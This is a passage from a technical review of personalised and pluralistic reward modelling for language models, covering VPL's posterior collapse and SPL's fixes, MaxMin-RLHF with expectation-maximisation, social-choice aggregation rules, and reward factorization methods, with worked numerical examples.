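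Noisy feedback and complicated text can't be the only causes of instability. VPL also collapsed in a run with the 8B model on Pets, where the sentences are short and the users never make mistakes. Its average accuracy on Pets was 75.3% with the 8B model and 99.7% with the 3B model.

Kim and Kim also blame sparse preference data, but one of their results is evidence against this. When they gave the 3B model only two to four comparisons per user on UF-P-4, instead of up to eight, VPL's active units rose from zero to 31%. Its accuracy still matched BT's, at 56.9%. Shrinking the reward head while keeping the data fixed would test more directly whether its capacity matters.

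*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses "posterior collapse" for a different, numerical failure in VPL. In two of the paper's simulated robot environments, the encoder began to output NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero), which ruined the training of the reward model. Smaller context sets often made training more stable. The collapsed encoders on UF-P, by contrast, output valid numbers that contain no information about the user.

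Some of Kalra and colleagues' other results look more like an ignored z. In one kitchen task, one user wanted a robot to operate a microwave and the other wanted it to operate a kettle. VPL's average accuracy was 63% for one user and 38% for the other, with standard deviations of about 39 points across five training runs. But the average over the two users was 50.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. A model that predicted one user's preferences in each run, whatever answers it received, would produce this pattern. The evidence is indirect, because accuracy doesn't show whether z differed between the users.

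### An imaginary user with the opposite taste

Kim and Kim looked for a difference between the encoders that collapsed and those that did not. They took a user's context set from Pets and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison, creating an imaginary user who always makes the opposite choice. Then they ran both sets through the encoder.

In the run that worked, the reversed user's mean was roughly the original mean with its sign changed. For example, an original mean of (0.8, −0.3) would become roughly (−0.8, 0.3). The variances stayed about the same. Both results make sense, because the reversed answers express opposite preferences but contain just as much information about a person. In the collapsed run, the encoder gave both users the same mean and variance.

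SPL trains the encoder to produce this mirror image by adding a guidance loss:

guidance loss = ½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the encoder's mean and ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and the swapped versions belong to the reversed user. The cosine between two vectors, cos, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first part of the loss is therefore 1 if both users have the same mean and 0 if their means are mirror images. The second part is 0 if the log-variances point the same way, and it has a smaller weight, η = 0.1.

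An encoder that ignores which response each user chose can't bring this loss to zero, because it gives the same output for a user and their opposite. But the cosine measures only direction, so means of 0.01 and −0.01 satisfy the guidance loss as well as means of 1 and −1, even though random draws with a standard deviation near 1 would hide such a small difference. This may be why the guidance loss did little by itself. When added to VPL on UF-P-4, it left the 8B model with no active units. With the 3B model, it raised active units to 46% but accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%.

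Requiring a mirror image also makes more sense for Pets than for UF-P. The context sets in Pets contain only choices between cats and dogs, so the reverse of a user who prefers cats is a user who prefers dogs, and the dataset contains both. The reverse of a UF-P user who values honesty always prefers the less honest response, and UF-P has no such user type. The imaginary user may still be useful, since it makes the encoder use the labels. VISTA, a later personalisation method, also uses the swap idea.

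### Reshaping the latent

VPL's encoder can output only one bell curve, even for a reader who might belong to either of two groups. SPL reshapes the bell curve with a normalising flow, a series of reversible steps that turn a simple distribution into a more complicated one.

Suppose z consists of two numbers, each drawn from a bell curve around 0. One step might add 2 to the second number if the first is positive and subtract 2 if the first is negative. The second number's distribution then has two peaks, near 2 and −2. SPL uses an inverse autoregressive flow, in which the adjustment to each number depends only on the numbers before it.

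The penalty requires the probability density of the final z, which the flow changes by stretching or squeezing the distribution. If a step doubles the scale of one number, the same probability covers twice the range, so the density halves and its logarithm falls by 0.69. Because of the order of the adjustments, the total change in log-density is a sum of such terms. The KL divergence no longer has an exact formula, so SPL estimates it by comparing the random draw's log-density under the encoder's distribution with its log-density under the prior.

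The encoder also outputs a vector c, which tells the flow about the user. An ordinary flow could use c in ways that destroy the mirror image, so SPL first splits it into two parts:

reversing part = ½ × (c − c_swap)

invariant part = ½ × (c + c_swap)

For example, if c is (3, 1) for a user and (−1, 1) for their opposite, the reversing part is (2, 0) and the invariant part is (1, 1). Swapping the user's choices changes the sign of the reversing part and leaves the invariant part alone. The reversing part reflects the direction of the user's choices, and the invariant part reflects background such as the subject of the questions. Each step of the flow then calculates

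new z = shift(old z, reversing part) + scale(old z, invariant part) × old z

so that the direction of the user's choices moves z, while the background only affects how far the step stretches it.

Kim and Kim prove that this arrangement has a tighter upper bound on departures from the mirror image than an ordinary flow with the same constants. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee that actual departures are smaller, but the split flow also did better in experiments. With the 3B model on UF-P-4, adding an ordinary flow to VPL raised accuracy from 57.0% to 58.0%. SPL reached 59.5% with an ordinary flow and 61.6% with the split flow. Two steps worked best. With the 8B model, accuracy was 60.6% with one step, 62.2% with two and 61.9% with four.

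### Letting z adjust the response

SPL's remaining change is to the reward head. Instead of just attaching z to the embedding of a response, SPL uses z to set a scale and a shift for every number in the embedding:

adjusted number = scale × original number + shift

Suppose that one number in the embedding measures how detailed a response is. A scale of 1 would suit a reader who likes detail, and a scale of −1 would suit one who prefers less. The reward head can therefore reverse a preference directly.

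Kim and Kim call this adaptive latent conditioning, because z should have more influence when it carries a clear signal and less when it is uncertain. The network has to learn this behavior, since they don't impose it with a separate rule. On UF-P-4, the change raised accuracy early in training.

It also helped with unreliable labels. On a version of UF-P-4 with a quarter of the choices flipped, SPL with the 3B model scored 61.4%, almost the same as on the clean data. It scored 58.1% without adaptive conditioning, and when the guidance loss was also removed, it collapsed and scored 56.9%.

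### SPL's results

With β at 0.000003, where VPL was comparatively stable, the average results over three training runs were:

| Test | Language model | BT | VPL | SPL | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 93% |
| UF-P-2 | 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 97% |
| UF-P-4 | 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| UF-P-4 | 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 96% |

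SPL also scored 100% on Pets with both language models. At least 70% of its units stayed active at every β, and its accuracy on UF-P-4 stayed between 61.5% and 62.5%, so developers would not need to tune β as carefully as with VPL. Training on UF-P-4 with the 3B model took 13.6 hours on one graphics card with SPL and 13.4 with VPL, and SPL used only 6% more memory.

The gain on UF-P-4 is 4.5 to 5 points, far more than the variation between training runs. The gain on UF-P-2 is only about one point, which is probably not due to chance either, since standard deviations across runs were about 0.2 points, but it would make little practical difference.

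It is less clear which parts of SPL are necessary. In tests with the 8B model on UF-P-4, every combination without the split flow had no active units and scored about 57%. The split flow alone scored 59.1%. Adding either the guidance loss or adaptive conditioning raised this to 62.1%, and using all three gave 62.2%, so the guidance loss added almost nothing when the other two were present. But with the 3B model, removing only the guidance loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. The split flow itself relies on the reversed user, so the swap idea matters for both models. A developer using a different language model still can't assume that any one component is optional.

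All these figures measure how well a reward model predicts the choices of simulated users. Kim and Kim give a formula for training a chatbot on SPL's rewards, but they test only the reward model.

### An active latent may still be useless

On UF-P-2, VPL with the 3B model had 88% of its units active at the middle β, but its accuracy was 62.4%, within 0.1 points of BT's. With the 8B model, 91% of its units were active at two values of β, and it was no more accurate than BT there either. These models had not collapsed by the usual measure, but they predicted users' choices no better than BT, which has no information about the user.

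The measure counts any variation in the encoder's means, including variation unrelated to taste. Each context set contains up to eight questions from a pool of 16, so an encoder could give different means to two people with identical tastes because they answered different questions. All of its dimensions might then be active even though z contained no information about anyone's preferences.

The threshold is also low. A variance of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Even if the means differ between types of user, the reward head may not use the difference.

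SPL's own results also show that models with similar shares of active units can differ in accuracy. Without the guidance loss, the 3B model on UF-P-4 had 79% of its units active, close to the full version's 82%, but its accuracy was three points lower.

Replacing z with noise is a better test, because it measures whether z affects the predictions. A developer could also give the reward model another user's z and see how far accuracy falls. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model isn't personalising, even if many units are active.

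### Two datasets under each name

VPL's scores in the 2024 and 2026 papers are hard to reconcile at first sight. Poddar and colleagues reported that VPL beat BT by 25 points on UF-P-2, and Kim and Kim found no difference. The table compares the 2024 experiments with GPT-2 and the 2026 experiments with Llama-3.2-3B:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BT on UF-P-2 | 49.8% | 62.3% |
| VPL on UF-P-2 | 74.8% | 62.4% |
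| BT on UF-P-4 | 53.5% | 57.1% |
| VPL on UF-P-4 | 61.5% | 57.0% |
| Size of UF-P-2 | About 4,000 pairs per user | 55,636 training samples |
| Size of UF-P-4 | About 7,500 pairs per user | 111,272 training samples |
| β | 0 | 0.000003 |
| Pool of context questions | 100 | 16 |

BT's score of 62% on UF-P-2 shows that the data differed from the 2024 version. In that version, the two users disagree about every pair, so a single reward can score only about 50%, whatever the language model. For BT to reach 62%, both users must have preferred the same answer on many pairs.

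The appendices support the same conclusion. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which their users agreed, which left different numbers of pairs per user in the two datasets. Kim and Kim describe no such step, and their UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 both average 27,818 training samples per user type. Filtering by disagreement would be unlikely to leave identical averages. Copying each pair with different context sets, as in the 2024 experiments, could enlarge a dataset but could not raise BT above 50%.

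Two versions could easily arise. Poddar, Wan and colleagues provide finished datasets with their published code, *vpl_llm*, and also commands for generating new ones, with different options for UF-P-2 and UF-P-4. A researcher who generated the data with other options could get different pairs under the same name.

How much could a model gain from knowing the user in the 2026 version of UF-P-2? The answer depends on how well it predicts the pairs on which the users agree:

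- Suppose it is right about 77% of them, which was BT's score in 2024 with a single user who valued honesty. BT's overall score then implies that the users agree on about 45% of pairs. Knowing the user could add about 15 points, and SPL gained only one of them.
- Suppose instead that it is right about only 63%. The users must then agree on about 94% of pairs, and knowing the user could add less than one point, so SPL has already gained everything available.

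The 94% figure is close to that of the original UltraFeedback data, where the 2024 filtering kept only 6% of pairs. Kim and Kim's plots also show that SPL clearly separates the UF-P user types. If SPL can distinguish the two users and still gains only a point, the more likely reason is that the users seldom disagree. Reporting accuracy separately for contested pairs would settle this.

The difference in data also changes how to interpret VPL's collapse. The reward model needed z to beat chance on the 2024 version of UF-P-2, but on the 2026 version it could improve a great deal from the text alone, which fits the idea that the reward head doesn't need z. If only 6% of pairs were contested, a random pool of 16 questions would also have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none that separated the two users.

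Other differences may have contributed. Kim and Kim do not list copies with different context sets among their settings. Even their smallest β leaves some pull towards the prior, while the 2024 experiments on UF-P had none. Training VPL on both versions with the same β and the same number of copies would separate these effects from the effect of the data.

Until someone does that, scores from the two papers are not comparable. SPL's 61.6% on UF-P-4 with the 3B model is almost identical to the 61.5% that VPL scored in 2024 with GPT-2, but the BT baseline was 57.1% in one paper and 53.5% in the other.

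## MaxMin-RLHF: a few groups, and one policy that protects the worst-off

VPL and SPL give every person their own vector, which the reward model may learn to ignore. A simpler approach is to assume that people fall into a few groups and train a separate reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this, then trains one policy for everybody to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off.

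A shared policy often has to compromise where a personalised one would not, but it needs no information about the current user. Shirali and colleagues add that developers may prefer a shared policy when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### What a single reward costs a minority

If 80% of people choose response A 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 10% of the time, A is the choice in 74% of the pooled labels. That is 16 points below the majority's rate and 64 points above the minority's.

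Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They compare a reward fitted to everyone's labels with the reward that fits one group:

reward mismatch ≥ ε × (1 − the group's share of the population) / 4D

The mismatch is the distance between the two rewards' parameters, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features the rewards use. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, 0.8 in the example. With more groups, ε measures how far one group's preferences differ from those of all the others. In the proof, "the minority" means the group whose preferences differ most, whatever its size.

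They then bound the alignment gap, which is the extra reward a group would get from a policy trained for that group alone:

alignment gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − share) / (64 × τ² × L × D²)

Here τ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, λ depends on how varied the features are, and L depends on the lowest probability that the policy assigns to any response. A large τ shrinks the bound because it keeps every policy close to the starting model.

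The printed formula is stronger than the proof supports. The proof squares the reward mismatch, so ε and (1 − share) should be squared too. In the example, their product would fall from 0.64 to 0.41. The gap remains positive, so the qualitative conclusion still holds.

The result also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, that the data are unlimited, and that a single reward can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities exactly. The last assumption usually fails when a mixed population compares three or more responses.

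Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. But if two groups have different ideal policies, no shared policy can match both, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces. The theorem is a reason to worry about pooling labels, but not a reason to choose max-min over other ways of sharing a policy.

### Sorting people with expectation-maximisation

Developers rarely know who belongs to which group. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between guessing people's groups and improving the reward models:

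1. Choose the number of groups and start with that many reward models, each slightly different.
2. In the expectation step, calculate how probable each model makes each person's choices, and use this to judge which group the person belongs to.
3. In the maximisation step, retrain each model on the choices of the people in its group.
4. Repeat until the groups stop changing.

Suppose that one model describes readers who like detail and another describes readers who like concise answers. A reader makes three choices. The detail model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the concise model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying gives

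detail model: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

concise model: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024

If the groups are equally large, the reader belongs to the detail group with probability 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.024), or 0.95.

Standard EM would keep this uncertainty by training the detail model on the reader's choices with a weight of 0.95 and the concise model on the same choices with a weight of 0.05. Chakraborty and colleagues instead assign each person to the one group whose model gives their choices the highest probability, so this reader's choices would train only the detail model.

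Their rule also leaves out group sizes. If only 10% of readers liked detail, the reader would have a 23% probability of belonging to the detail group after the first choice and 70% after all three. The rule would assign the reader outright to the detail group in both cases.

EM is closely related to the variational inference in VPL. With only a few groups, the expectation step of standard EM can set q to the exact posterior without an encoder. The maximisation step then raises the evidence lower bound by improving the reward models. In the example, log p(D) is −1.332. Outright assignment puts all of q on one group and gives a bound of −1.378, which is 0.046 lower. This gap is small because the reader's group is nearly certain. For a reader who fits both groups equally well, the gap would be 0.69.

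Standard EM never worsens the fit to the training data from one round to the next, but it can settle on a poor grouping after an unlucky choice of starting models. Shirali and colleagues similarly object that in EM-DPO, which learns a policy for each type of user, EM adds complexity, comes with no guarantees, and can identify the types only under additional assumptions.

### Latent preference coding

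Variational inference can also learn discrete categories with neural networks. *Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) replaces VPL's bell curve with a codebook, a list of learned vectors. A prior network uses the prompt to predict a probability for each vector. A posterior network predicts these probabilities from the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice. Training again maximises an evidence lower bound.

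VPL's way of drawing z doesn't work for discrete codes, so the system uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The system uses these weights to combine the code vectors into z, then adds z to the language model's internal state before the model chooses each word. The weights come from the posterior network early in training and increasingly from the prior network later, since only the prior network works without a label.

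The codes describe kinds of prompt, not groups of people. For example, a maths problem might need a rigorous answer, while another prompt might need an informative answer of a certain length. Two users who type the same prompt get the same distribution over codes. Gong and colleagues leave differences between people to future work.

They added the method to DPO and two related algorithms, using three language models and UltraFeedback data. The average score on four benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 3.0 points in all nine combinations of algorithm and model. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose in seven combinations and fell slightly in two. With DPO and Llama-3-8B, accuracy was highest with about 32 to 64 codes.

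Two further tests show how much the method depends on the prompt. When Gong and colleagues flipped half of the training labels and marked the affected prompts, the method's advantage over DPO grew. When they instead chose at random whether helpfulness or truthfulness decided each label, and the prompt didn't indicate which, the method improved on DPO's accuracy by only 1.6 points on truthfulness and 0.5 on helpfulness. Users with different tastes are more like the random case, because a prompt often won't reveal the user's taste.

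### The max-min rule

Once each group has a reward model, the developer still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose that 80% of readers like detail, 20% like concise answers, and both groups find a medium answer acceptable:

| Answer | Reward for the 80% | Reward for the 20% | Weighted average | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Concise | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
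| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The weighted average favors the detailed answer, but max-min selects the medium one because its lowest reward from any group is higher than any other answer's lowest reward. Max-min would select the same answer if the groups were 99% and 1% of readers, because it doesn't take group size into account.

Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian principle that a society should maximise the welfare of whoever has least. For a policy, it becomes

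maximise: lowest average reward of any group − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

In each round of training, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and finds the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward. When another group has the lowest average, the algorithm switches to that group.

Max-min doesn't always lead to a compromise answer, because a policy can vary its responses. If the medium answer were worth only 0.4 to each group, the policy would do better to give detailed answers half the time and concise answers the other half, for an average reward of 0.5 per group.

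*MPO* (2025) describes max-min as a generalisation of the weighted average, obtained by always choosing the weights that are worst for the policy. In the example, any weight between 40% and 60% for the minority would also select the medium answer, so a developer could get the same result by counting the two groups about equally.

### What the experiments found

In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of simulated users preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. The case was fairly easy because each group was almost indifferent to what the other wanted.

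The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4 simulated the users. The test included three pairs of groups with opposite tastes. In one pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school child could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. EM sorted all the users correctly after four rounds.

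Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on the elementary and PhD groups in different proportions. With equal groups, accuracy was 66.8% for the elementary group and 70.4% for the PhD group. When elementary users outnumbered PhD users ten to one, the accuracies were 71.6% and 42.0%.

They then compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won. The ratios are the sizes of the two groups in the single-reward training data, with the larger group first:

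| Policy | Elementary | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

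At a 10:1 ratio, ordinary RLHF left all three minorities with answers that GPT-4 rated worse than the untrained model's. MaxMin-RLHF's win rates for these minorities were 10 to 15 points higher than ordinary RLHF's, with no apparent harm to the majorities. With only 50 prompts, chance could easily move a single win rate by 10 points, but MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority in all three datasets.

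The advantage over a single reward trained on equal groups is much smaller, at 8 points for the PhD group and 2 to 3 for the other two. This is probably the fairer comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their EM training data as evenly split and report only one MaxMin result per dataset, so the experiments don't show whether EM would find a group that others outnumber ten to one.

MaxMin's win rates with the friendly and unfriendly groups add up to 113%, which is also odd. If GPT-4 had judged the same answers on friendliness alone, every win with one group would have been a loss with the other, and the rates would have added up to 100%. Either both groups also valued something else, such as clear writing, or the policy gave them different answers.

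*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from separating preferences during reward learning. In a controlled setting without noise, this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6.

### How many groups?

EM needs the number of groups in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues knew there were two groups in the Tulu2 test and trained two reward models, but a developer with real users would have to guess the number.

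If the number of groups is set too low, one reward model has to serve people who disagree, and max-min protects only their average. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of how an average can mislead. One group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of the same size chooses it 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The model is off by 60 percentage points for each group, but its predictions average to 50%, which is correct for the population as a whole.

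If there are too many groups, each reward model has few people to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) partly remedies this by also learning features that the groups have in common. Its advantage over MaxMin-RLHF was largest when the minority was small. The paper also calculates that the extra data needed for the max-min objective grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how much the groups' reward models differ in how strongly they favour some responses over others. Halving Δ therefore requires 16 times as much extra data.

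A developer could try several numbers of groups and keep the one that best predicts held-out choices, much as Gong and colleagues compared codebook sizes. But a group with only 1% of the people barely affects overall accuracy, so this test could miss the people that max-min should protect.

### Comparing one group's reward with another's

Max-min only makes sense if a reward of 0.6 means the same thing for both groups, and preference labels can't show whether it does. Adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards in the table above wouldn't change the labels. But the lower of the two groups' rewards would then be 1 for the detailed answer, 0.6 for the medium one and 0 for the concise one, so max-min would switch to the detailed answer.

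Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums of the groups' rewards are the only rules of this kind that survive such changes. This rules out max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together.

A developer could fix the zero point, for example by measuring each group's reward as its improvement over the starting model. Max-min would then raise the smallest improvement. But this treats the starting model as a fair baseline, and a group that the model already served badly would get no extra help. Converting rewards to win probabilities, as VPL-SPO does, also removes the arbitrary constants, but the result then depends on the comparison set.

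### Should the worst-off group decide?

A very small group can control the outcome. Suppose one answer is worth 5 to 99% of people and 1 to the rest, and another is worth 1.1 to everybody. Max-min picks the second answer, which is worth 3.9 less to the 99% and 0.1 more to the remaining 1%.

Careless annotators could cause a similar problem. If some of them clicked at random, EM might put them in a group of their own, with a reward model that gives every response about the same score. If that score was the lowest, the algorithm would keep optimizing a reward that no answer can raise, and nobody else's preferences would affect the policy.

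*APPA* (2026) objects to max-min partly because it discards the rewards of every group except the worst-off, and training can stall once that group improves. Its alternative gives every group some weight, gives more to groups that have done badly so far, and returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that adaptive weights of this kind served the worst-off group better than a plain average did. They also scored about 0.99 out of 1 on a fairness index, although that index would be perfect even if every group were served equally badly.

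Utilitarians reject special treatment for the worst-off and maximise the average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this by arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms. Shirali and colleagues also favour the average, but accept that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight. Extra weight would let a developer protect a minority without giving it complete control. The developer would still have to decide what one unit of reward is worth to each group, and defend the weights openly.

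### Choosing a rule in the open

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should take such decisions with the help of social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. They give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three established voting rules produce three different winners:

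- C wins the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
- A wins an instant runoff. C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- B wins under ranked pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule discards the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In the example, each option wins one, so the rule gives a three-way tie.

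No voting rule avoids every problem. Conitzer and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If such a rule always respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, then one person must be a dictator, whose preferences always override everyone else's. The theorem doesn't apply to max-min or the weighted average because they use the sizes of rewards as well as their order, so they need rewards that are comparable between groups.

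Developers can also allow more than one answer. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives each person an equal share of the probability to place on their favourite option. If two people like only A and a third likes only B, this produces A two-thirds of the time. Maximising total reward would always produce A, and max-min would produce each option half the time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the response may be fairer on controversial questions. They also suggest using voting rules that elect several winners, so one response could list a few representative answers.

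None of these rules protects people whose preferences the developer never collects. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to decide who should give feedback before deciding how to combine it, perhaps by choosing annotators the way governments select citizens' assemblies.

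## Variational reward factorization: each user as a blend of shared preference types

MaxMin-RLHF puts each person in one group, while VPL gives each person a vector of their own. Reward factorization falls between the two. It scores every response on a few scales that all users share, called basis rewards, and gives each user a weight for each scale:

reward for user u = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + w_K × φ_K

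Suppose φ₁ measures conciseness and φ₂ measures friendliness. Response A scores 3 for conciseness and 0 for friendliness, and response B scores 1 and 4. A reader with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 2.4 and B a reward of 1.6, and so picks A 69% of the time. A reader with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives them rewards of 1.2 and 2.8, and so picks A 17% of the time.

The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will think of a film from the ratings of people with similar taste. A table of the rewards that 1,000 users give to 10,000 responses has 10 million entries. If eight basis rewards explain all of them, 8,000 user weights and 80,000 basis scores are enough to fill in the table. Nobody can list every response to every prompt, so for a language model, a neural network calculates the basis scores from the text. The developer doesn't need to specify the basis rewards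 in advance, because training finds them along with the weights. Describing a new user then takes only K weights, usually about ten.

### Three ways to find a new user's weights

*LoRe* (low-rank reward modeling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pre-trained reward model frozen and learns one matrix that turns its 4,096-number embedding of a response into basis rewards. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of these, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Training fits the matrix and all the training users' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss. For a new user, the matrix stays fixed and only the weights are fitted to the user's few choices. This can go wrong when those choices are very few. If a user has made one choice, and three basis rewards favour the chosen response by 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, the best fit gives all the weight to the first basis reward, although the choice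 barely distinguishes it from the second.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that allows negative weights, so a user can dislike what a basis reward measures. Doubling all the weights and halving all the basis rewards would leave every prediction the same, and ambiguities like this make training unstable. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few patterns that explain most of a table, and then refines the result with a penalty on large weights. For a new user, the basis rewards are already known, so finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression. Each question PReF asks is the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given what the previous answers show about the weights. It did as well with 15 such questions as with more than 40 random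 ones.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal-point model from psychology, in which each person prefers whichever response is closest to an imaginary perfect one. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, which are fixed in one version and depend on the prompt in another. A new user's weights again come from fitting that user's choices while everything else stays fixed, and someone who has made no choices can start at the average of the training users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) points out that PAL learns weight vectors only for users seen in training, so every newcomer needs this extra fitting.

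Bose and colleagues show that the prompt-dependent version of PAL is a special case of reward factorization. PAL's fixed version blends people differently. If its space treats length as a straight line, a user halfway between readers who want 50 words and readers who want 350 has an ideal answer of 200 words. In reward factorization, one basis might give 50-word answers a score of 4 and another might give 350-word answers a score of 4, with each giving 0 to all other lengths. A user who is an equal blend of the two then gives either extreme a reward of 2 and the 200-word compromise a reward of 0.

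Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to their weights. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging for weights learned from 15 choices, especially since the basis rewards came from simulated users. But no volunteer saw an answer adapted to someone else, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

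Training PReF requires several people's judgments of the same pair of responses, which most preference datasets lack. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore relied mainly on language models to simulate users.

### From choices to a distribution

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to these methods. First, they estimate each user's weights separately, so a user with two or three choices gets little help from what the model has learned about other users' weights. Second, they produce a single set of weights for each user, with no indication of how reliable it is.

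Variational reward factorization (VRF) replaces the fitting step with an encoder, as in VPL. VPL passes the encoder's output straight to the reward model, but VRF first compares it with K shared preference types. Each type has its own basis reward and is represented by a Gaussian with a learned centre and spread in a 64-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues got the best results with 8 or 12 types, depending on the dataset.

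The encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a separate Gaussian. It takes the average of the two responses' embeddings, which reflects what the responses have in common, and the difference between them, which reflects the direction of the choice. VRF then multiplies the Gaussians together. The product, after rescaling, is another Gaussian, whose mean is the average of the individual means weighted by precision (one divided by the variance).

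For example, suppose that in one dimension a user's first comparison gives a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.25, so the precision is 4. The second comparison gives a mean of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so its precision is 1. The product has

mean = (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / (4 + 1) = 0.6

variance = 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2

The product puts the user much closer to the first comparison's mean because that comparison was more informative. A plain average of the two means would be 0, as if the comparisons cancelled out. The standard deviation falls to 0.45, below that of either comparison, and would keep falling as the user made more choices.

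But the product's variance doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree. If the second comparison had also given a mean of 1, the variance would still be 0.2. Since the encoder looks at one comparison at a time, a user who contradicts themselves gets as narrow a distribution as a consistent one, if each choice looks equally clear on its own. Lee and colleagues describe two PRISM users with ten comparisons each, and attribute one user's wider distribution to choices that span five types instead of two. Under their formula, however, the extra width must come from comparisons that the encoder rated as less informative individually. VPL's encoder processes all of a user's comparisons together, so it could in principle detect a contradiction.

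### From the distribution to weights

VRF calculates the distance from the user's distribution to each type, then converts the distances into weights that sum to one, with closer types getting larger weights. The distance is the squared Wasserstein distance, which for these Gaussians is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, averaged over the dimensions.

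Suppose there are two types, with means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5. The user's mean is 0.6, so the squared distances are about 0.16 and 2.56. If the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest type, is 1, the weights are

exp(−0.16) / (exp(−0.16) + exp(−2.56)) = 92%

for the first type and 8% for the second. Had VRF taken a plain average of the two comparisons, the user would have been equally far from both types and the weights would have been 50% each.

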